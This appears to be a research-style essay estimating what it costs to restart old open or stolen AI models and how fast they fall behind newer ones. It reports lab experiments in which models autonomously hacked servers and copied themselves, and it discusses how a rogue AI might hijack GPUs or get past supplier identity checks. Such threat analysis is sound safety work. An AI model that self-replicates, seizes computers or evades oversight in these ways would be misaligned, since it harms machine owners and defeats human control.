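For data-centre chips, Guan and colleagues estimate that NVIDIA shipped 15 to 20 million in the four years to January 2026, based on $472 billion of data-centre revenue and the chip prices above. Dividing the revenue by those prices gives 12 to 19 million, and some of the revenue came from networking equipment, so the top of their range looks a little high. But NVIDIA has sold many more chips since then. Twenty million chips would fill 2.5 million eight-chip servers, though many are in larger racks, and a few companies own a large share of them.

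### Where the two example models fit

| Machine | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary laptop | Too large | Too large |
| Gaming card | Too large | At 4 bits, if the computer also has about 330 GB of fast ordinary memory; at most 39 tokens per second |
| GB10 workstation, 128 GB | Too large at 4 bits | Too large |
| Mac Studio, 256 GB | At 4 bits; at most 6 tokens per second | At 2.70 bits, with little room to spare |
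| Mac Studio, 512 GB | At 8 bits; at most 3 tokens per second | At 4 bits; at most 65 tokens per second |
| Eight-chip server | At 8 bits; 49.6 tokens per second measured on H200s | At 4 bits on H100s or 8 bits on H200s; roughly 100 tokens per second assumed |
| Two linked H100 servers | At 16 bits | At 8 bits |

All speeds are for one user. Those for the Macs and the gaming card are upper limits, calculated from how many bytes the machine must read for each token, and real speeds will be lower.

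At six tokens per second, Llama takes about two minutes to write a 500-word answer and about two days to write a million tokens. That speed is tolerable for someone curious about the model, but it's a serious handicap for an agent that has to take hundreds of steps in sequence.

Long inputs slow these machines further. In Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple’s Mac Studio*, a 256 GB Mac took 10 to 25 minutes to read the longest inputs to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a recent open model, while two linked GB10 workstations took less than five minutes. Much of the difference came from software. On another recent model, GLM 5.3 Flash, a specialised program made the Mac generate text three times as fast as the general-purpose llama.cpp. Someone restarting a 2024 model on a Mac may have to use the slower general-purpose software.

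A machine without enough memory can still run the model by rereading the weights from disk for every token. On a laptop drive that reads 7 GB per second, a 4-bit Llama would produce one token every 29 seconds, and a 500-word answer would take six hours. The 203 GB file also has to fit on the drive, and the most common amount of free space in the November Steam survey was between 100 and 249 GB. There is no minimum price for running the model, but below about $10,000 it runs too slowly for almost any purpose.

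The original, unquantized 16-bit Llama takes up 810 GB, which fits on four linked 256 GB Macs that cost about $45,000 in total. The 16 H100s that Meta used would cost at least $400,000. Apple claims that four linked Mac Studios run models up to three times as fast as one, according to Digital Trends' *Apple's M5 Ultra Mac Studio gets a huge AI boost* (2026). Even if the four Macs shared the work perfectly, they would run the 16-bit Llama at only six tokens per second.

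### Cheaper until March 2025, dearer since

The cheapest new machine that could hold each model at 4 bits, without relying on slow ordinary memory, has changed as follows:

| | At release | March 2025 | Late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Four H100s, about $120,000 | 256 GB Mac Studio, $7,499 | 256 GB Mac Studio, $11,299 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Eight H100s, about $208,000 | 512 GB Mac Studio, $9,499 | 512 GB Mac Studio, $22,299 |

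The prices at release cover only the chips and use Epoch AI's estimates of what an H100 cost. The two Macs for Llama have the same amount of storage and the best processor of their generation.

Almost all of the fall happened at once, when Apple began selling desktop computers with this much memory. The first two columns show how much money it took to run the model at all, but they don't compare equal machines, because the H100s are far faster. After that drop, the price rose by half for Llama and more than doubled for R1. TechRadar calculates that Apple's upgrade from 96 GB to 512 GB cost $9.62 per gigabyte in 2025 and costs $37.26 now.

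For part of 2026, nobody could buy these machines new. Apple withdrew the 512 GB option in March and the 256 GB option by May, leaving 96 GB as the most memory available in that Mac model. New Macs with 256 GB began shipping in late September, and the 512 GB version went on sale a month later. The 512 GB version costs more than two 256 GB machines, and Pandey (2026), in *512GB Mac Studio arrives with a jaw-dropping price*, recommends comparing the two options.

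People buying a machine to run R1 have two ways around the increase. They can run the 2.70-bit file, which is nearly as good as the original, on the smaller Mac. Or they can keep the model's experts in ordinary memory and add a gaming graphics card, although memory and graphics cards have become more expensive too.

### What fits on a gaming card

Epoch AI found in 2025 that a single RTX 5090, which then cost less than $2,500, could run models that performed as well as the world's best had 6 to 12 months earlier.

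Epoch AI compared open models small enough for the card, with at most 33 billion weights, to the leading models of any size. It looked at when each group reached the same scores on four measures: a test of PhD-level science questions, a broad knowledge test, an index that combines several benchmarks, and ratings based on users' votes. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 52 on the combined index in December 2024. Less than eight months later, a Qwen model with about 31 billion weights scored 53.

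Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the gap in real use may be somewhat longer. In its data, the gap can also depend heavily on the measure, so a single number leaves a lot out. In March 2025, Google's Gemma 3 27B was almost level in users' votes with a leading model released less than five months before. On the science questions, it was about level with a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, 16 months earlier. The difference could be due to tuning, or to people liking the way Gemma writes.

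The study compares new small models with old large ones, so it doesn't show that a gaming card can run the old ones. Epoch AI lists the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion weights and gives its score on the science test as 31%. In April 2024, ten months later, Microsoft's Phi 3 Medium scored 33% with only 14 billion weights, so someone with a gaming card could match GPT-4 on this test. To run GPT-4 itself, they would have needed the file, which OpenAI has never released, and at least 29 such cards to hold it at 4 bits. Llama 3.1 405B needs at least seven cards, which would cost $46,000 today.

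The card in the study now costs more than two and a half times as much. In Germany, Hardwareluxx's *GeForce RTX 5090* (2026) reported prices from €7,176 on 30 November, down from a peak above €8,000. But anyone who just wants a capable model no longer needs that card. Kim's 3-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B takes up about 10 GB, so it fits on a 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti, which cost $761 in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*.

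This small model is probably better than R1 at competition mathematics, since it scored about 20 points higher on AIME problems, though the problems may have come from different years' exams. In July 2026, 36% of Steam users had a graphics card with at least 16 GB of memory, according to TechRadar's *Steam survey shows GPUs with 16GB are now the most popular* (2026). If that share is roughly right, about 70 million people can run a strong 2026 model at home, but hardly any of them can run Llama 3.1 405B on the same card.

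### Buying and renting

Higher prices affect people differently depending on whether they pay for hardware, already have it, or take it without permission.

A hobbyist with $8,000 could have bought a Mac to run Llama in March 2025 but can't now. Suitable machines are also hard to get. Tom's Hardware reports a wait of 13 to 15 weeks for a Mac Studio, and Lenovo stopped taking orders for its GB10 workstations while the magazine was testing similar ones.

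Renting has a much lower threshold. Eight H100s cost about $22 an hour at the $2.74 per chip that customers were paying in October 2026, and $36 at Nebius's list price. Running Llama at 8 bits for five hours would cost between $110 and $180. Even if rents doubled, most people who wanted to try the model for an evening could still afford it. Running it all year costs $192,000 at the lower rate, and doubling that would exclude nearly every individual and many small companies.

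Buying a machine may be cheaper than renting for someone who wants to run a single conversation for more than a few weeks. Four H100s, enough to run Llama at 4 bits, rent for about $11 an hour at $2.74 each. After 43 days of continuous use, the rent would equal the price of a 256 GB Mac. The H100s would produce many more tokens in that time, so this comparison matters only to someone who cares more about having the model available than about its speed.

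### Machines people already have

People who already own suitable hardware can still use it when chip prices rise, but they give up more by doing so. A server used for a hobby could instead earn $22 an hour from a customer. Someone who bought a 512 GB Mac in 2025 is in the same position, because that computer now costs more than twice what they paid.

The number of machines that can run an old model keeps growing even when hardware gets more expensive, because each year's sales add to the stock. In an October 2026 study summarised in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Jason Li estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once if they were based on frontier models, or billions if they were based on efficient open models. A few copies of an old model would need a negligible share of that memory.

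Most of this capacity belongs to large companies that track how their chips are used. The more relevant owners are probably universities, start-ups and smaller firms that bought a server or two and don't keep them busy. A student or employee with a login can often use such a machine without anyone checking which model they load. They are limited by whether their university or employer has an idle server with at least 203 GB of GPU memory. Higher rents may leave fewer servers idle by encouraging owners to rent them out.

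### Machines used without permission

A machine's memory matters more than its price to a thief or a rogue AI running on hijacked computers, though owners may guard expensive chips more carefully.

The best experimental evidence comes from Guan and colleagues, who built a computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) and tested it on an isolated laboratory network. The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one GPU with 80 GB of memory. Machines with a suitable GPU could run their own copy of the model, and the others relied on them for all their reasoning. At the start of each test, GPUs outside the network provided that reasoning.

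In 15 seven-day runs, the worm took control of an average of 23.1 of the 33 machines (70%) and placed working copies of itself on 20.4. The paper gives 73.8% instead of 70%, apparently by dividing by the 31.3 machines whose weaknesses the worm correctly identified. The worm took about five days to reach half the network, which Guan and colleagues attribute to the hundreds of model calls each machine required.

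These rates would be much lower on a real network, because every test machine had at least one deliberate weakness, none had active defences, and nothing separated one part of the network from another. The researchers have never run the worm outside the laboratory. The experiment also showed that a few machines with enough memory can support many without it, which is more useful than the rates for understanding how old models could be restarted. A clean-up that found and secured the GPU machines would leave the remaining copies of the worm unable to reason.

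The worm's model was small. By the 80% rule, an 80 GB GPU such as the H100 can hold about 130 billion weights at 4 bits, less than a third of Llama 3.1 405B. Running Llama therefore takes at least three hijacked H100s in one server, and in practice four. This limits the possible hosts to multi-chip servers, which are far fewer than the millions of separate chips. Newer chips will weaken this protection, because a single B300, with 270 GB, can hold the 4-bit Llama.

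Many small machines could in principle share a large model, each holding some of its layers. Eight gaming PCs with 32 GB cards have enough memory for the 4-bit Llama. Each token would have to pass through all eight in turn. If each transfer over the internet took 30 milliseconds, the delays alone would limit one conversation to about four tokens per second, which is not much slower than a Mac. But the model would stop running whenever an owner switched off a PC or started a game, unless spare machines held the same layers. It would also create constant traffic between strangers' computers, which defenders can look for.

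Ordinary criminals also value hijacked GPUs, which they can use for fraud, mining cryptocurrency or running their own AI models. An AI looking for GPUs to hijack would be competing with these criminals, and would often find that they had already taken the machines.

### Skill and access to the file

Money is probably not the main limit for most old models. Running a famous open-weight model takes modest skill. Linking several desktop machines is harder, though hobbyists publish instructions. Running a stolen closed model without its serving program is harder still.

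Access to a model's weights matters much more than access to a suitable machine. Anyone can download R1, so everyone with a suitable machine can run it. But if only five people have a copy of a dangerous closed model, the risk is about the same whether a million or ten million others own a machine that could run it.

This limit can disappear overnight. If one holder puts the weights on a public file-sharing network, the number of people able to restart the model grows from a handful to everyone with suitable hardware. A 4-bit copy of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes four and a half hours to download at 100 megabits per second. The number of suitable machines starts to matter after such a leak, and the cheaper the hardware has become by then, the more people gain the ability to restart the model.

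### Checks by suppliers

Companies that rent out chips can ask who their customers are, refuse some of them and cut off anyone they catch causing harm. These checks work best against large orders. A customer who wants eight H100s for an afternoon looks like thousands of others, and hosts generally don't inspect what customers load into memory. A host could compare files against the checksums of known dangerous models, but this would catch only exact copies, because quantizing a model changes its files' checksums.

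Suppliers' checks also differ between countries, and a customer refused by one supplier can try another. Sellers of Macs and gaming cards have no comparable checks. Requests for identity documents or a bank account could still be an obstacle for an AI acting alone, which would need a human accomplice or a stolen account to get past them.

### Motive

Most people who could restart an old model have no reason to, because better ones are free and run on cheaper machines. The exceptions include researchers, people attached to a particular model (as many were to GPT-4o), and those who want something only that model does. If the model is a rogue AI, people who sympathise with it or hope to use it as a weapon might also have a reason.

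Even if such people are rare, a large enough pool will contain some. If *n* people have both the file and a suitable machine, and each independently has a probability *p* of restarting the model in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p*, the chance that any one person with the weights restarts the model, is one in a thousand, the chance that at least one of them does is 1% for ten people, 10% for a hundred and 63% for a thousand. With ten thousand people, a restart is practically certain. Each additional person therefore adds most to the risk when few people have the weights. Somebody will always be running a copy of public models such as R1 and Llama. If only a few people hold the file for a closed model, keeping that number small affects the risk more than any plausible change in chip prices.

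Restarting a dormant copy may not require a person who wants to do it. A small program left on an ordinary computer could start the copy years later if it had access to a suitable machine.

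## How fast an old model falls behind

Anyone who restarts Llama 3.1 405B today gets the same model Meta released in July 2024. Its absolute capability, meaning what it can do on a given task with given tools, does not change after training, but its relative capability, meaning how it compares with the best current models, drops whenever a laboratory releases a better one.

How much it matters that an old model has fallen behind depends on the job. Some jobs have requirements that stay the same, so if Llama could translate an ordinary business letter well enough in 2024, it still can. It stops being good enough for a job only if the requirements change, either because rivals get better or because the world changes. For example, code that Llama writes from memory may not run on software released since its training.

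### Points on a capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Among non-reasoning models, the top score rose by 6 points a year.

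| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 129.0 | 139.7 |
| Gap to the best public model at release | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Gap to Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 33.5 | 22.8 |
| Gap to the trend, December 2026 | 39.9 | 29.1 |

The last row extends the trend beyond Epoch AI's data, which end in August 2026. The 90% interval for the leading score in early December runs from 165 to 175, so Llama's gap could be from 36 to 46 points.

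Llama fell behind by about 17 points a year between its release and June 2026, faster than the trend. It came out two months before the first reasoning models, which started almost five points above the older trend. R1 was already a reasoning model and fell behind by about 14 points a year.

### From points to tasks

Index points have no natural unit, so a gap of 14 points means little by itself. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, uses a more concrete measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

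In March 2025, the best time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach up to 27 hours and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year. (Going from 1 hour to 27 in 20 months would be a doubling every 4.2 months, but the 27-hour figure comes from a newer, harder set of tasks.)

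*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons for several older models. The table lists them beside Epoch AI's scores. The values for the two example models are estimates that assume the horizon grows by a constant factor per point of Epoch AI's score between GPT-4 and o1.

| Model | Index score | Time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 126.2 | 4 minutes |
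| Llama 3.1 405B | 129.0 | About 6 minutes (estimate) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 139.7 | About 26 minutes (estimate) |
| o1 | 142.7 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 12 hours |

The 16 points between GPT-4 and o1 correspond to a tenfold increase in task length, while the 12 points between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6 correspond to an 18-fold increase. A year's progress on the index therefore represents a larger increase in task length at the top of the scale. The figures for the best models are also the least certain, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

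By these estimates, the best public models can handle tasks about 270 times as long as Llama can and 60 times as long as R1 can. METR fits a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

*success rate* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*k*),

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* the model's time horizon, and *k* a number that sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a fifth as long as its horizon, *k* is 0.86. With that assumption, the curve gives these rates:

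| Time horizon | One-hour tasks | Eight-hour tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 minutes (Llama 3.1 405B) | 12% | 2% |
| 26 minutes (DeepSeek-R1) | 33% | 8% |
| 27 hours (best public models) | 94% | 74% |

These are averages over many tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An old model with a short horizon may therefore still be reliable at a few long tasks.

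### How far the gap carries over to real work

METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Real work is messier, and models do worse at it. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the task lengths implied by Epoch AI's index with those measured on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the index implies tasks 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' data do.

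New models do worse on messy work, but that doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between old and new models, because an old model would do worse on it too. However, Naam finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. An old model may therefore be falling behind more slowly on real work than on benchmarks.

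An old model still falls behind quickly. Between March and October 2026, the share of four-to-eight-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed on their own rose from 13% to 35%. Seven months of progress is worth about 8 points on Epoch AI's trend, a fifth of Llama's gap, so a model 8 points behind would succeed on such tasks only a little over a third as often as the newer one.

How fast an old model falls behind also depends on the type of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where laboratories can check answers automatically and train on the results. Progress may not have sped up elsewhere. An old model is probably closer to the best current models at writing a persuasive letter than at fixing a large program.

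Comparisons with public models may also understate how far behind an old model is. METR investigated Anthropic's internal models and estimated that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is much less clear from public models alone. Outsiders can't easily check the evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If the estimate is right, a model stored today will fall behind faster than Llama or R1 did.

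### The lag of open-weight models

New open-weight models are much closer to the leaders than these two old ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when a public closed model first matched each open model's score on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

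The three-month figure applies only to the newest open model. Any given model's lag grows by at least a day every day. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag, for example, grew from 64 days on 4 November to 93 on 3 December. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out and is now 934 days behind, or just over two and a half years. R1's lag has grown from 130 days to 812.

Other measures give similar lags for new open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates from METR's data that open models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. In July 2026, Kimi K3 reached a level on Epoch AI's index that GPT-5.4 Pro had passed 133 days earlier. The blogger yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the lag peaked at almost 10 months around December 2024 and had narrowed to 2 to 3.5 months by mid-2026.

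The lag also indicates how long a stolen closed model would stay ahead of openly available ones. If someone stole the best released model today, anyone could probably download an equally capable one within three to six months. The stolen copy would then have little advantage in general ability, though it might stay ahead for longer in some specialised skill. A stolen unreleased model could keep its lead for longer, because Raschka counts only released models.

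Even small open models have passed Llama and R1. A Qwen model with 35 billion weights, released in April 2026, scores 145 on Epoch AI's index, 16 points above Llama and 5 above R1. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* says that companies did not use R1 for economically valuable work, whereas the recent open models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the same coding and agent tasks as closed models. R1's benchmark scores may therefore overstate how well it works as an agent.

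### One task across several generations

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, has published the most direct evidence on how much a model generation matters for a rogue AI. For its May 2026 paper, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, it gave models from several generations the same task of breaking into a vulnerable server and setting up a working copy of a language model there. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused and adds Epoch AI's scores for comparison.

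| Model | Release | Index score | Successful runs | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 143.0 | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 156.5 | 12 of 36 | 33% |
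| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | February 2026 | 144.0 | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | April 2026 | 145.0 | 4 of 31 | 13% |

The success rate rose from almost zero with Opus 4 to four runs in five with Opus 4.6, nine months later. The two Qwen models are the same size and both ran on a single A100, so the improvement between them did not increase the cost of running the model.

Some of these differences could be chance. If the two Qwen models were equally able, all four successes would still have gone to the newer one about 9% of the time. The evidence for the newer Qwen model is stronger at an earlier stage of the task, where it gained full control of the server in 81% of runs, compared with 36% for its predecessor. The difference between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 could also be chance, but the jumps to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are much too large for that.

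Opus 4 broke into the server and gained full control of it in all 36 runs, but it copied the weights in only eight and got the copy working in two. Opus 4.5 copied the weights in 32 of 37 runs, but then usually failed to get them running. Each generation got further through a long chain of steps, which is consistent with METR's time horizons.

A newer model could also beat a much larger, older one. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of runs on one A100, while a 122-billion-weight model from the previous Qwen generation succeeded in 19% on two H100s.

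The copies could continue the process. For copies made by the 122-billion-weight model, the success rate was 9% at the next step and 6% at the one after. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three others, one after another, in 2 hours 41 minutes.

The targets were deliberately weak. Each had a single easy flaw and no active defences, the login details were in places where real systems seldom keep them, and the prompt identified the machine to attack. The rates would be far lower against ordinary servers. Easy targets may also hide differences between generations, because all three Claude models broke in almost every time. The closed models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

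Excluding refusals makes sense for studying rogue AI, since a system trying to copy itself would not refuse. This raises some models' success rates a lot. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and counting those as failures would lower its success rate to 15%.

Palisade didn't test Llama 3.1 405B or the original R1. Both score below Opus 4 on Epoch AI's index, so they would probably fail the whole task nearly every time. The index is only a rough guide here, because Qwen3.6-35B-A3B succeeded four times while GPT-5, which scores five points higher, never did.

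### Better tools for the same weights

An old model can improve without any change to its weights if someone gives it better tools or a better scaffold, the program that feeds a model information and carries out its actions. The gain can be large. Thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes ARC Prize results in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. Astra is a new model, though, and an older one might be less able to use such help.

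In the self-replication experiments by Pan and colleagues, a 2024 Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights succeeded in 70% of attempts with a simple scaffold, though it didn't have to break in first. Opus 4, a far stronger model, completed the equivalent part of Palisade's task in only two of 36 runs. The experiments differ too much for a precise comparison, but Pan's result suggests that a weak model with a suitable scaffold can complete a task that a stronger model fails without it.

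Many of the later failures in Palisade's study look fixable. They typically happened because the model ran out of room for text or a file transfer took too long, which a better scaffold could prevent. Palisade had not tuned its scaffolds for the task or for any particular open model.

However, new tools usually help new models too. In 2026, Palisade tested all the Claude and GPT models with the same scaffold, and Opus 4 still did far worse than Opus 4.6. METR chooses and adjusts a scaffold for each model it tests, so its published time horizons already include much of the benefit that scaffolds could provide at the time.

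Tools can only partly get around an old model's limits. Llama accepts at most 128K tokens of input, and the median request in the coding sessions that Quilici and colleagues replayed had 88K. A scaffold would often have to summarise or discard earlier work to stay within Llama's limit, leaving the model to act on incomplete information.

A restarted old model could also choose what to do and pass the difficult steps to a recent open model running on the same machine. The pair could be much more capable than the old model alone, as long as the old model could describe those steps clearly and judge whether the results were right. The evidence on scaffolds doesn't show how well this would work, but delegation is the most plausible way for an old model to keep up without changing its weights.

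### Further training

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further, does change the weights, but it keeps most of what the original training cost. DeepSeek's models show how much it can add:

| Model | Date | Index score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 142.0 |

DeepSeek built V3 and R1 from the same base model, so most of the 6.6-point gap between them probably came from training R1 to reason. The gap equals almost half a year's progress at the current rate. The May update added 2.3 points, but the frontier trend rose by about 5 over the same four months, so R1 still fell further behind.

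Llama 3.1 405B came out before reasoning training was common, so that training might still give it a large one-time gain. If it gained as much as DeepSeek's model did, it would rise to about 136 points, still more than 30 points below the December 2026 trend.

Training also takes more memory than running the model, and someone has to supply the examples and check the results. These requirements matter most for a hobbyist who restarts a copy on a single desktop computer. A rogue AI would have another reason for caution, because further training might change its goals as well as its abilities.

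### Fixed bars and moving ones

Once a model is good enough at a task with a ceiling, it matters little that newer models are better. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a small model running on the phone. A model that recognises the common diseases will be just as useful in five years, unless new diseases appear. Mozilla makes a similar point about current open and closed models, and considers either good enough for tasks of under eight hours. The two old models can handle only much shorter tasks, with estimated horizons of under half an hour.

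Some dangerous abilities also require only a fixed level of capability, so a model can remain dangerous even after newer models have far surpassed it. If a model could help a novice make a particular weapon in 2024, a copy restarted in 2034 could give the same help. It would be no less dangerous in this respect unless someone had restricted the materials or developed a countermeasure.

Competitive tasks are different because the bar moves. Examples include trading against other AI systems, selling programming work, and breaking into computers whose owners use newer models to find and fix flaws. Palisade's results give a rough idea of how quickly success could disappear. Suppose the chance of success depends only on the difference between a model's index score and the difficulty of the task, and follows an S-shaped curve through the results for Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. If the difficulty then rises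 by 14 points a year, a model that starts at 81% declines as follows:

| Time since the model matched the task | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| At the start | 81% |
| 3 months | 54% |
| 6 months | 26% |
| 10 months | 6% |
| 12 months | 3% |

This is an illustration based on one task and one family of models, and the curve fits poorly in the middle, predicting 41% for Opus 4.5 when the actual figure was 16%. Real defences also improve unevenly. A server that nobody has updated since 2024 is as easy for an old model to break into as it was then, while a well-maintained one may have become much harder within weeks.

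A copy of an old model that has to earn money for its own hardware competes with newer models that do better work on cheaper machines. To keep its customers, it would have to sell its output for less than it costs to produce. Lower running costs don't help it much, because whatever lowers them usually makes newer models cheaper to run too. A copy running on stolen computers, or with a sympathetic owner who pays the bills, doesn't have to compete in this way.

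## Whether cheaper restarting outweighs obsolescence

Cheaper hardware lets more people restart an old model, but each restart does less damage as newer models improve. For attacks on well-defended targets, old models have become obsolete much faster than hardware has become cheaper. For harms that need only a fixed level of skill, nothing offsets the growth in the number of people able to run the model, which continues until everyone who wants to run it can afford to.

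### Access and performance

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper and more efficient computing. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard set of photographs cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance each year.

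Their paper is about training. It treats performance as a function of money, in two steps:

*performance* = *algorithms*(*hardware*(*investment*)).

Over time, a dollar buys more computing operations as hardware improves, and each operation yields more performance as algorithms improve. Pilz and colleagues imagine a large company, a smaller company and an individual, each with a constant budget. The large company reaches a new capability first, then the smaller one, and eventually the individual. By then the large company is well ahead again. They conclude that the biggest spenders will usually discover dangerous capabilities first and have some time to prepare defences before others catch up.

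Somebody has already paid to train a stored model, so better training methods don't make it cheaper. Once the holder can pay the minimum cost of running it, they get everything the model can do. Spending more buys extra copies, faster output or longer reasoning, but not a better model. The access effect therefore still applies, but more weakly, through improvements in chips, serving software and quantization. The performance effect helps only people using newer models.

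Pilz and colleagues point out that publishing a model's weights lets others avoid the cost of training and can't be reversed. Theft has the same effect. A stolen frontier model is as good as the best models when it is taken, so defenders have no head start unless the copy stays dormant for a while.

They also discuss two kinds of task. The first has a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so further progress hardly matters, and small developers can catch up. The second is zero-sum competition, such as trading or a court case, where a slight advantage can bring most of the reward. An old model stays useful longer on the first kind of task, where the required performance is fixed, than on the second, where it rises as competitors improve.

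### A model of the trade-off

A simple model shows how the two trends combine. It is an illustration, and the rates in it are made up. The expected harm in a year is

*total harm* = *N* × *p* × *H*,

where *N* is the number of people who could restart the old model, *p* the chance that any one of them does so that year, and *H* the average harm from a restart.

Suppose *p* stays constant, the cost of restarting falls at a rate *g*, and *N* grows in proportion to *cost*^(−*e*). If *e* is 1, halving the cost doubles the number of people. If *e* is 2, it quadruples the number. If the harm per restart falls at a rate *d*, then after *t* years

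*total harm* = *starting total* × exp((*e* × *g* − *d*) × *t*).

Total harm rises as long as *e* × *g* is greater than *d*. (These are continuous rates, so a cost that halves every year has a *g* of 0.69.)

The table shows four cases, all with *e* = 1 and a starting total of 1:

| Case | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 7 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost and harm per restart both halve each year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
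| Cost stays flat, harm per restart halves each year | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Cost halves each year, harm per restart stays the same | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 |
| Cost halves each year, harm per restart falls by 30% a year, pool can grow only tenfold | 1.4 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

If the cost of a restart and the damage each restart does both halve every year, total damage stays constant when *e*, the elasticity of restarts with respect to cost, is 1. The damage is spread over more restarts, though. After five years there are 32 times as many, each doing a thirty-second of the damage. If *e* were 0.5, total damage would fall by 29% a year, and if *e* were 2, it would double every year.

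**If prices stay flat**, only obsolescence changes total harm, which shrinks quickly. H100 rents were roughly flat in 2026 by SemiAnalysis' composite measure, while most other chips became more expensive. But a shortage only delays the access effect. If prices later return to their old trend, so does the number of people who can afford to run the model, and total harm ends up where it would have been without the shortage.

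If an old model can help a novice make a weapon and nobody develops a countermeasure, the harm it can do stays fixed, so *d* is zero and the total grows as fast as the pool. If the cost falls by a more modest 25% a year, the total doubles every 2.4 years. Better models don't necessarily help defenders against this kind of harm. Pilz and colleagues think biotechnology may favour attackers, because even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model.

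Only a limited number of people have both the file and a reason to run it. In the example, all of them can afford to run it after 3.3 years. Total harm peaks then at about three times its starting level and falls below the starting level three years later.

The number of people who can run an old public model for short sessions is probably near its limit already, because most people who seriously want to try one can afford to rent a server for an evening. Running a large model all year costs far more, so the number who can do that still has plenty of room to grow. For a closed model, the limit is the number of people who have the weights.

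### Rates closer to the evidence

Before rents rose in 2026, a lone operator's cost of running the two example models fell by somewhere between 5% and 55% a year. If *e* = 1, the pool of people would have grown by a factor of up to 2.2 a year.

The harm from a break-in attempt can fall far faster. In the illustration based on Palisade's experiments, a model's success rate drops 27-fold in a year, from 81% to 3%, if its targets get harder to attack as fast as the best models improve. The pool would then have to grow 27-fold each year to keep the number of successful attacks constant. Even if costs halved each year, *e* would have to be about 4.8.

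A jump like that happened once, when Apple began selling desktop computers with enough memory to run Llama, but a jump of that size is very unlikely to happen every year.

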